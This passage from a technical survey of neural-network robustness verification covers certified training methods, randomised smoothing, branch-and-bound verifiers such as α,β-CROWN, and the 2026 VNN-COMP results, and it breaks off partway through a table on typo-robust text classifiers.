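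The difficulty appears even with two inputs between 0 and 1. Their maximum can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The input of the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, and the upper bound on the maximum is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2. At (1, 1) this bound equals 1.5, although the maximum of the two inputs cannot exceed 1.

Verification is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any polynomial-time bounding method must return "unknown" for some robust networks, even if it relaxes more units together.

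## 2018 to 2026: classifiers built to be certified

Fast bounds fail to verify many robust networks. Certified training steers a network's weights towards values for which these bounds succeed.

Certification usually fails on networks that were not trained for it. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels on the training images, so it does not discourage large positive and negative terms that cancel each other. Interval arithmetic ignores the cancellation and gives a very wide range. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, but it does not directly limit how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the ball. In the MNIST comparison by Tjeng and colleagues, a PGD-trained network had more than four times as many such ReLUs as a bound-trained network of the same design. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) write in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness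 via Convex Combinations* that formal guarantees for adversarially trained networks cannot be obtained in a feasible time.

### Training on a bound

Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point the attack has found, which can be lower than the true worst-case loss in the ball. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It computes a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other score across the ball, then calculates the usual loss from these bounds.

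With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). For the example network with c = 2.5, which is robust in the square of radius 1, it takes these values:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the original input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True lowest in the ball | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Linear bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

If training can adjust the weight w of the second input, the hidden units become h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2), with w = 1 in the original network. The true lowest margin is c − 2 for every w from 0 to 1, so lowering w does not change the true worst-case loss. But the interval bound is c − 2(1 + w), which rises as w falls. When w is below 0.25, the bound proves the network robust, and at w = 0 it is exact.

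At w = 0 the network ignores x2, so it will mislabel some other inputs if x2 is needed to tell their classes apart. Certified training often has this side effect on real networks too, making them easier to verify but less accurate.

### Interval training

Gowal and colleagues made this approach work with interval bounds, the loosest kind. Their loss combines an ordinary term with a worst-case term:

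L = κ·(loss on the original scores) + (1 − κ)·(loss on the worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. Then κ gradually falls to 1/2 while ε gradually rises to the target radius or somewhat beyond. ε must rise slowly because intervals at the full radius are so wide at first that training becomes unstable.

Training a small MNIST network with Gowal and colleagues' method took 3.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for training on Wong and Kolter's bound. The shorter training time allowed Gowal's group to train larger networks and try more settings. Certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 rose from a previous best of 80.68 per cent to 91.95 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 21.78 per cent to 32.04 per cent.

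Interval training made the interval bounds tighter, but not equally so in every case. On the MNIST network, interval bounds alone certified 91.79 per cent of the test images, almost as many as a mixed-integer solver. On CIFAR-10, the solver certified 0.5 percentage points more than interval bounds at 8/255, but nearly 6 points more at 2/255.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. On images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the interval-trained network labelled 15.96 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 6.13 per cent at 1/255. Random guessing would label 0.1 per cent correctly. A PGD-trained network labelled 48.48 per cent of the unaltered images correctly and 29.97 per cent under attack, but it was not proven robust on any of them.

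### Why looser bounds often train better

A tighter bound estimates the worst-case loss more accurately, so one would expect it to train a better network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to one ordinarily trained network and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a larger area means a tighter relaxation.

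| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox row is the most informative. hBox keeps exact formulas through the linear layers and uses intervals only for undecided ReLUs, and it certifies everything that intervals certify on any given network. The best weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best weights for intervals. Training with hBox still did worse than training with intervals, so the problem must be in the search for weights.

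Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. Some make the loss jump when a weight changes slightly, and some make it vary so irregularly that training gets stuck. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the jump with a single unit, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x runs from −1 to 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN's lower line has slope 1 when w is positive, which gives a lower bound of w, and slope 0 otherwise, which gives a lower bound of 1. Suppose training is trying to raise this bound from w = 0.1. Following the gradient increases w, although decreasing w to just below zero would immediately raise the bound to 1.

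Balauca and colleagues removed the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the network's weights. In one of their comparisons, ordinary gradients gave 91.23 per cent certified accuracy with intervals and 90.04 per cent with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN. With averaging, DeepPoly did better, at 91.88 per cent against 90.46 per cent for intervals. This supports the explanation, though the gain over plain interval training was only 0.65 percentage points.

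### Mixing attacks and bounds

Interval training penalises a network for outputs that no input in the epsilon-ball can produce, while PGD training misses some of the possible outputs. Most of the leading methods since 2022 combine the two.

SABR runs an attack and then applies interval bounds to a small box around the point it finds. The box has radius λε and is centred on that point, shifted if necessary to fit inside the ball. In the example network with w = 1, an attack might find (1, 0). With λ = 0.25, the box is then centred on (0.75, 0), so x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25. Each hidden unit is at most 1.25, which gives a margin of c − 2.5. The true value is c − 2, and intervals over the whole ball give c − 4. Because the small box can miss the worst point, the SABR loss is not a valid bound in general. The final certificate is still sound, because a separate verifier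 checks the whole ball after training.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, is simpler still. It adds the two losses with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_interval

In the example, with c = 2.5 and α = 0.5, the loss is the average of 0.47 and 1.70, or about 1.09. On CIFAR-10, α values near 0.5 worked best at radius 8/255, but at 2/255 the best values were between 0.001 and 0.01. When the ball is small, a powerful verifier can make up for loose intervals, so training needs to tighten them less. The certified accuracy then depends on the verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list 51.35 per cent using fast bounds, while De Palma and colleagues certified 63.24 per cent by splitting undecided cases.

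*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures the tightness of interval bounds with a score that is close to 1 when the bounds are nearly exact. Interval training on a small CIFAR-10 network raised the score to 0.98 at large radii. A SABR network at a radius of 2/255 scored only 0.182 but still had a certified accuracy of 57.7 per cent.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether the best mixture is the one closest to the true worst-case loss, which they estimated by running a verifier for 15 seconds on each pair of classes. The networks with the best combination of ordinary and worst-case loss were often not the ones whose training loss had matched the estimate most closely. Better results came from overestimating the loss at 2/255 and underestimating it at 8/255.

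Two methods from 2026 train the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one, called the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* applies this to several mixed losses, including SABR and MTL-IBP. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the new network to match the teacher's scores and leaves the interval loss unchanged.

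### How accurate certified networks are

The 2026 verification competition included six MTL-IBP networks as hard test cases. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' accuracy on all 10,000 test images. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network that most papers in this field use. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
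|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

De Palma and colleagues had reported 63.24 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.44 per cent at 8/255 for the same method in 2023. At the larger radius, certified accuracy has hardly changed in three years, although accuracy on unaltered images rose from 53.35 to 57.19 per cent. The interval training of 2018 is only about three and a half points lower at that radius.

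Kaulen and colleagues examined whether the newer methods are better than the old ones. Each method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one combination of settings. A method can therefore look better because its developers spent longer tuning it or chose a different balance. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already compared methods in a common library, but Kaulen and colleagues object that its tuning often favoured certified accuracy at the expense of accuracy on unaltered images. They ran an automated search with 300 trials per method and benchmark, and kept every combination that no other beat on both measures.

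Old methods improved a great deal. At a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2019, rose from 71.52 to 76.78 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and from 53.97 to 59.86 per cent certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP remained ahead at this radius, with SABR higher on accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly higher on certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy. Plain interval training reached 35.35 per cent certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.27, but the two are indistinguishable because retraining with different random seeds changes results by up to half a point.

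The study also found that published figures overestimate performance on new images. Researchers commonly choose settings by test-set results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the search at 2/255 using images held back from the training data, every method did worse on the test set. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but the share of new images that would get one is probably lower than the published figures.

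### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network's design. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. If the margin has constant L and equals m at an input, the label cannot change within radius m/L of that input. If instead each score has constant L, the top score can fall while another rises, so the certified radius is m/(2L).

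In the example network the margin has constant 2 under ℓ∞, which gives a radius of c/2, the exact answer. But finding the exact constant of a large network is hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers is easy but gives a loose bound. In the example, each of the two weight layers can double a change, so the product is 4 and the radius is only c/4, no better than intervals give. Designers therefore use layers that cannot enlarge a change, which keeps the product at 1 for any depth. Certifying an input then takes a single run of the network. SortNet (2022), which has this property under ℓ∞, reached 54.84 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.39 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255, according to De Palma and colleagues. That is almost 5 points more than the CNN-7 in the 2026 competition. At 2/255 SortNet certified 56.94 per cent, well below MTL-IBP.

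### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far depend on the internal structure of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method that needs only the network's outputs. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every feature of x.

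Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x as class A with probability p, where p is above one half. Then g returns A for every input within ℓ2 distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p under noise around x, the probability can drop fastest as x moves for a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between A and everything else. If the noise stays on A's side with probability p, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving x straight to the boundary lowers the probability to one half, and no shorter move can lower it that far for any base classifier that starts with probability p.

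With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If the input shifts by 0.5, A still has a probability of at least about 91 per cent.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. It runs f on many noisy copies, counts how often A comes up, and calculates a lower limit on p that is correct with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. If 9,900 out of 10,000 copies come out as A, that limit is about 0.9865, and the certified radius drops from 1.16 to 1.11. If the limit is one half or less, the certifier abstains. At 99.9 per cent confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, which more samples can reduce but not eliminate.

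The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. An attacker may still find a tiny change that fools the base classifier f, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to deploy g. Each prediction then takes many runs of the network, and a certificate typically takes tens of thousands. Jovanović and colleagues note that this extra computation rules the method out for some applications.

In return, the method works with networks far too large for the verifiers described above. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The base classifier must recognise noisy images, so they trained it on images with added Gaussian noise. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it hides more of the picture, which lowers p.

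Gaussian smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ changes. If all d features change by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.021, or about 5/255. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the same ℓ2 radius gives only 0.003, less than one brightness step. Raising σ in proportion to √d would restore the radius, but the noise would soon hide the image. Researchers use different kinds of noise for other distances, such as randomly deleting pixels for Hamming distance.

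### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same radius

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the best known empirical robust accuracy is 73.71 per cent, while the competition's CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent. These figures come from different networks, so the 38-point gap does not measure the error of any one attack or verifier.

The verifier ran out of time on 1.34 per cent of the test images and settled the rest, so CNN-7's true robust accuracy is between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent. At 2/255 the range is wider, from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy by more.

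Nearly all of the gap at 8/255 must therefore come from somewhere else. Some of it may come from adversarial examples that the attacks on the record network missed. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that PGD failed to break in 200 steps with ten restarts, although an exhaustive search found a change within the ball that made the network classify it as a 2. Missed examples probably don't explain the whole gap, because the record network's true robust accuracy would have to be about half the measured figure. Better attacks have usually lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by far less. For example, Mądry's group published a CIFAR-10 figure in 2017 that is less than two points above what its released network scores now.

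More likely, the record network is much more robust and nobody can prove it. Part of the difference is visible before any attack, since the record network labels 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly and CNN-7 only 57.19 per cent. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from requiring CNN-7 to be certifiable, because the record network also had far more training images and computing power. A certified network trained with the same resources might narrow the gap.

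The gap between empirical and certified robust accuracy is even wider on larger images. De Palma and colleagues cite an ImageNet classifier with an empirical robust accuracy of 57.70 per cent at a radius of 4/255. Their own best certified accuracy, on downscaled ImageNet images, was 13.30 per cent at a radius of only 1/255.

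## 2019 to 2026: branch and bound and the verification competitions

Certified training makes a network easier to verify, but fast bounds alone still leave many inputs undecided. Branch and bound settles many of them by splitting the problem into cases, as exact verifiers do, and applying a fast bounding method to each case.

A verifier of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Run an attack. If it finds an adversarial example, stop and return "not robust".
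2. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, return "robust".
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by fixing one undecided ReLU as on or off or by halving the range of one input.
4. Bound the margin in each case and discard every case with a positive bound.
5. Go back to step 3 with the cases that remain. When none remain, return "robust". If time runs out first, return "unknown".

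Mixed-integer solvers search in a similar way, but they solve a linear program for each case. The specialised verifiers use looser bounds that take milliseconds to compute, so they can examine far more cases in the same time.

### Splitting the example network

With c = 2.5, the two-input network is robust in the square of radius 1, but linear bounds gave a lowest margin of −0.5. Branch and bound completes the proof with two splits, first on the input of h1 (x1 + x2) and then on the input of h2 (x1 − x2).

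| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | proved |

As in the mixed-integer search, turning h1 off settles the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 whether h2 is on or off. The case where h1 is on needs a second split because the triangle for h2 still allows an output of 1 at the corner (1, 1), where the real unit outputs 0.

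Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete because a linear program can settle any case in which every unit is fixed as active or inactive, but n undecided units can produce up to 2^n cases. The choice of which unit to split first matters a lot, because a split that barely raises the bounds still doubles the work.

Splitting an input range also works on this network. Cutting the range of x1 at 0 gives bounds of about 1.17 for the left half and −0.17 for the right. Cutting the right half again at 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof. This approach suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

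### β-CROWN and split constraints

α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier so far, comes from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. The team began work on it in 2020, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. The α part tunes the slopes of the lower lines in the linear bounds, and the β part deals with splits.

Fixing h1 as off sets its output to 0 and limits the case to inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Ordinary linear bounds use the first fact but ignore the second, because their last step minimises a linear function over the whole ball. This did no harm in the example, but in a larger network the minimum often lies outside the case.

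Suppose that for some other network, the bound in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 came out as 1 − x1 − 0.5·x2. Its lowest value over the square is −0.5, at (1, 1), but x1 + x2 is 2 there, so that point does not belong to the case. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the split constraint to the bound:

1 − x1 − 0.5·x2 + β·(x1 + x2), with β ≥ 0

Inside the case, x1 + x2 is never positive, so the new term never raises the expression, which remains a valid lower bound there. With β = 0.5 the expression becomes 1 − 0.5·x1, which is at least 0.5 over the whole square and proves the case. The choice of β matters, because with β = 2 the lowest value is −1.5, which is worse than without the new term.

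α,β-CROWN finds good values of β and of the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every permitted value gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out for many cases at once.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation can violate. In the example network, the k-ReLU inequality 2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, and adding it to the relaxation proves robustness at c = 2.5 without a split.

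α,β-CROWN uses two methods based on cutting planes. GCP-CROWN builds such inequalities into the linear bounds with multipliers like β. BICCOS derives new inequalities from cases the verifier has already proved. For instance, if it has shown that no adversarial example has units 3 and 7 both on, then at most one of their on/off switches can equal 1, and that inequality tightens the bounds in the remaining cases.

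In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a region where the bounds already rule out an adversarial example, then recomputes the bounds for the rest. Kaulen and colleagues describe it in their report on that year's competition.

On the example network, clipping makes splitting unnecessary. The first linear bound, 0.5 − x1, is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so any adversarial example must have x1 between 0.5 and 1. In this smaller box, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line for each ReLU changes from 0.5·z + 1 to 0.8·z + 0.4, and the bound on the margin becomes 1.7 − 1.6·x1. Its lowest value is 0.1, so the network is robust.

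The developers report that clipping can reduce both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one set of problems about the stability of neural-network controllers.

### NeuralSAT and PyRAT

NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. The solver chooses states for the ReLUs one by one, and a bounding method checks whether an adversarial example is still possible. If none is possible, the solver looks for the choices that caused the conflict and records a rule against repeating that combination.

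Suppose the solver first sets h2 to on in the example network and then sets h1 to off. The margin is now at least 0.5, so there is a conflict. The conflict doesn't depend on h2, because turning h1 off is enough to guarantee that margin. NeuralSAT can therefore learn the rule "h1 must be on" and never has to try turning both units off. In a network with hundreds of undecided units, one short rule can rule out very many combinations.

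PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, encloses the possible values of each layer in zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of error terms. Several units can share the same term, which preserves some of the dependence between them. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. According to its website, it traces back to a workshop in 2019. The competition covers local robustness and many other properties, such as whether the power flows a network predicts stay within the limits of the grid.

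Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits normally add up to no more than six hours. Entrants and outside researchers propose the benchmarks, and entrants vote on them. The benchmarks that at least half the entrants support make up the regular track, and the others go into an extended track. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses either more processor cores or a GPU.

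On each benchmark, the tool with the most points (10 for a correct verdict, −150 for a wrong one) gets a score of 100, and the others get proportional scores. The maximum total for the 24 benchmarks of the 2026 regular track is therefore 2,400, and a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

### The results of 2026

In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from seven tools the year before. The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table, from the report by Ladner and colleagues, shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, the baseline that runs an attack and two bounding methods but never splits.

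| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the instances. That share is somewhat flattering, because nearly a third of them belong to a single benchmark of very small networks, on which it solved everything. On the rest it solved 91 per cent.

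SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so the more elaborate tools are ahead mainly at proving properties. The gap in proofs varies greatly between benchmarks. On three malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On two CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127, although that benchmark excluded images that plain CROWN can verify.

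α,β-CROWN has now won six times in a row. In 2024 it came first on all 21 benchmarks, according to the University of Illinois. Its developers also propose many of the problems, including seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, which might seem to give them an advantage. But α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 of the others, and its only losses were on three of its own team's benchmarks.

NeuralSAT came second in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason's ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025), and again in 2025, ahead of PyRAT. In 2026 both PyRAT and the newcomer vibecheck overtook it. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025 and 2026, while PyRAT moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU. The organisers also penalised NeuralSAT for answers they counted as wrong, which reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. Without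 those penalties, it would still have beaten PyRAT.

The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so the scores for the two years are not comparable. Results on the 45 ACAS Xu networks can be compared over a longer period. In 2017 Reluplex spent about 110 hours on a single property of these networks and left four of them undecided. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, covering ten properties, within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

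### A verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck came within 66 points of first place in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written mostly or entirely by a language model following a programmer's instructions. They write in the competition report that the agent mostly ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

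Most of the methods vibecheck combines come from published work, including linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and star sets, which describe a region by linear constraints. Wehbe and Bak describe its GPU-based solver for branch and bound as "maybe new".

Vibecheck had the highest score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks and received no penalties for wrong answers. Bak's group also entered nnenum, an older verifier, which came eleventh with 489.3 points. Nnenum took part in about half as many benchmarks as Vibecheck, so the gap in their scores exaggerates the difference in quality. Two people with a coding agent nearly matched a tool a university team had been developing for six years. The two could build on that team's published methods and open-source code, and Bak had long experience with verifiers, so the result does not show how well an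 agent would do at inventing a new method or working for someone without that knowledge.

### Time limits on certifiably trained networks

The six MTL-IBP networks described in the previous section are among the hardest to verify, even though their training was meant to make proofs easier. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed them as a benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5 per cent, and on 14 per cent of those for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The 2,994 timeouts alone took nearly 35 days of computing time.

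Kaulen chose 60 of these queries for the competition, deliberately favouring hard ones. α,β-CROWN had already failed to finish 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 adversarial examples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved no robustness, so every proof of robustness on this benchmark required branch and bound.

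Verifiers can prove almost nothing about some types of network. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose units output only −1 or 1, which makes them easy to run on small devices. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of the other nine. The jump from −1 to 1 is harder to enclose between straight lines than the bend of a ReLU.

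### Network size and the number of changing inputs

The table shows that a network's number of parameters (weights and constants) is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the regular track is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that takes full-size ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 instances but solved only 123 of 200 instances on vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

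| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
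| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

The solved shares do not rank the networks by difficulty, because the designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks left out easy images.

The VGG16 instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. The network's first layer has about 3.2 million units, but each takes input from a patch of only three by three pixels, so changing a single pixel that isn't on the image's edge affects at most 576 of them. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the allowed change is small, most units stay on or stay off for every allowed change, so they don't need to be split.

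When only a few inputs vary, a verifier can also split the ranges of those inputs, however large the network is. The image generators, for example, have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers control the picture.

A proof for VGG16 is therefore weak evidence of how well verifiers would do on ImageNet classifiers in general. Their success depends on how many units remain undecided, and that number depends on how many inputs can change, how far they can move and how the network was trained. Results are much weaker when every pixel can change, as they were for the downscaled ImageNet images in the previous section.

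### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size. They multiply computed values together and apply functions such as the exponential, so fixing a unit as on or off no longer makes the calculation linear. α,β-CROWN instead splits the input range of a curved function into shorter pieces, because straight lines fit the curve more closely over a shorter range.

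The two image classifiers in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the image to one another. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255.

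The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, although it came tenth overall. The organisers counted these proofs as correct because no tool had found a counterexample. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence of correctness, since the benchmark's designers had left out every image for which a strong attack succeeded. The designers also warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs. A false proof here would not change the order of the top two tools.

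The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, covers only a small part of a language system. A separate language model first turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verified network, which has 128 hidden units and about 4,200 parameters, then assigns this list to one of two classes, for example users asking whether they are talking to a machine and users saying anything else.

The designers altered letters and words in a sentence and had a language model rephrase it. Each version was represented as a list of 30 numbers, and the region for each proof was the smallest box containing all these lists. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A proof covers every point in the box, but another rephrasing may fall outside it. The numbers in a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence.

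NeuralSAT's developers have also started working on language models. Their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT*, which Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards verifying large GPT models with a bounding method. Such models have billions of parameters, while the two classifiers in the vision-transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 each.

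## Since 2021: checking every input of a small input space

Branch and bound relies on bounds for a network's internal calculations, so each new kind of layer needs its own relaxation. When the set of permitted inputs is finite and small enough, a simpler method is enumeration, which runs the classifier on every input and compares the labels. Enumeration is sound because it checks every input, and complete because the list is finite. It needs no model of the network's internals, so it works for a ReLU network, a transformer or a set of hand-written rules. If the inputs are checked in order of their distance from the original, the first adversarial example found is also the nearest.

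### The size of a Hamming ball

For n yes-or-no features, the number of inputs that differ from the original in exactly i features is C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The Hamming ball of radius k therefore contains

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

inputs. The table gives this number for a 28-by-28 image whose 784 pixels are either black or white.

| Flips allowed (k) | Inputs in the ball | Time at a million per second |
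|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 307,721 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 80,315,705 | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 15.7 billion | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 2.45 trillion | 28 days |
| 6 | 319 trillion | 10 years |

A million evaluations a second is realistic for a small network on one processor core. A large network may manage only a thousand, which makes every time in the table a thousand times longer. The evaluations are independent, so a thousand cores running the small network could finish k = 5 in about 41 minutes, but would need more than a year for k = 7.

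With few enough features, a program can check the whole input space. Twenty binary features give 2^20 inputs, just over a million, which take about a second to check. A table of the results is then enough to determine the robustness of every input at every radius. Forty features give 2^40 inputs, or 1.1 trillion, which take nearly 13 days. For the black-and-white image, there are 2^784 inputs, a 237-digit number, so a program can check every input only within a small radius.

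### Typing errors in film reviews

The same formula applies to text if each character has only one permitted replacement. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested networks that read a film review character by character and decide whether it is favourable. Each review could contain up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The longest review had 206 versions with at most one error, 21,116 with at most two and 1,436,026 with at most three, but allowing four errors produced too many versions to enumerate.

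The next table compares the networks' accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change, with their accuracy when every version of a review must get the right label.

| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under attack | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
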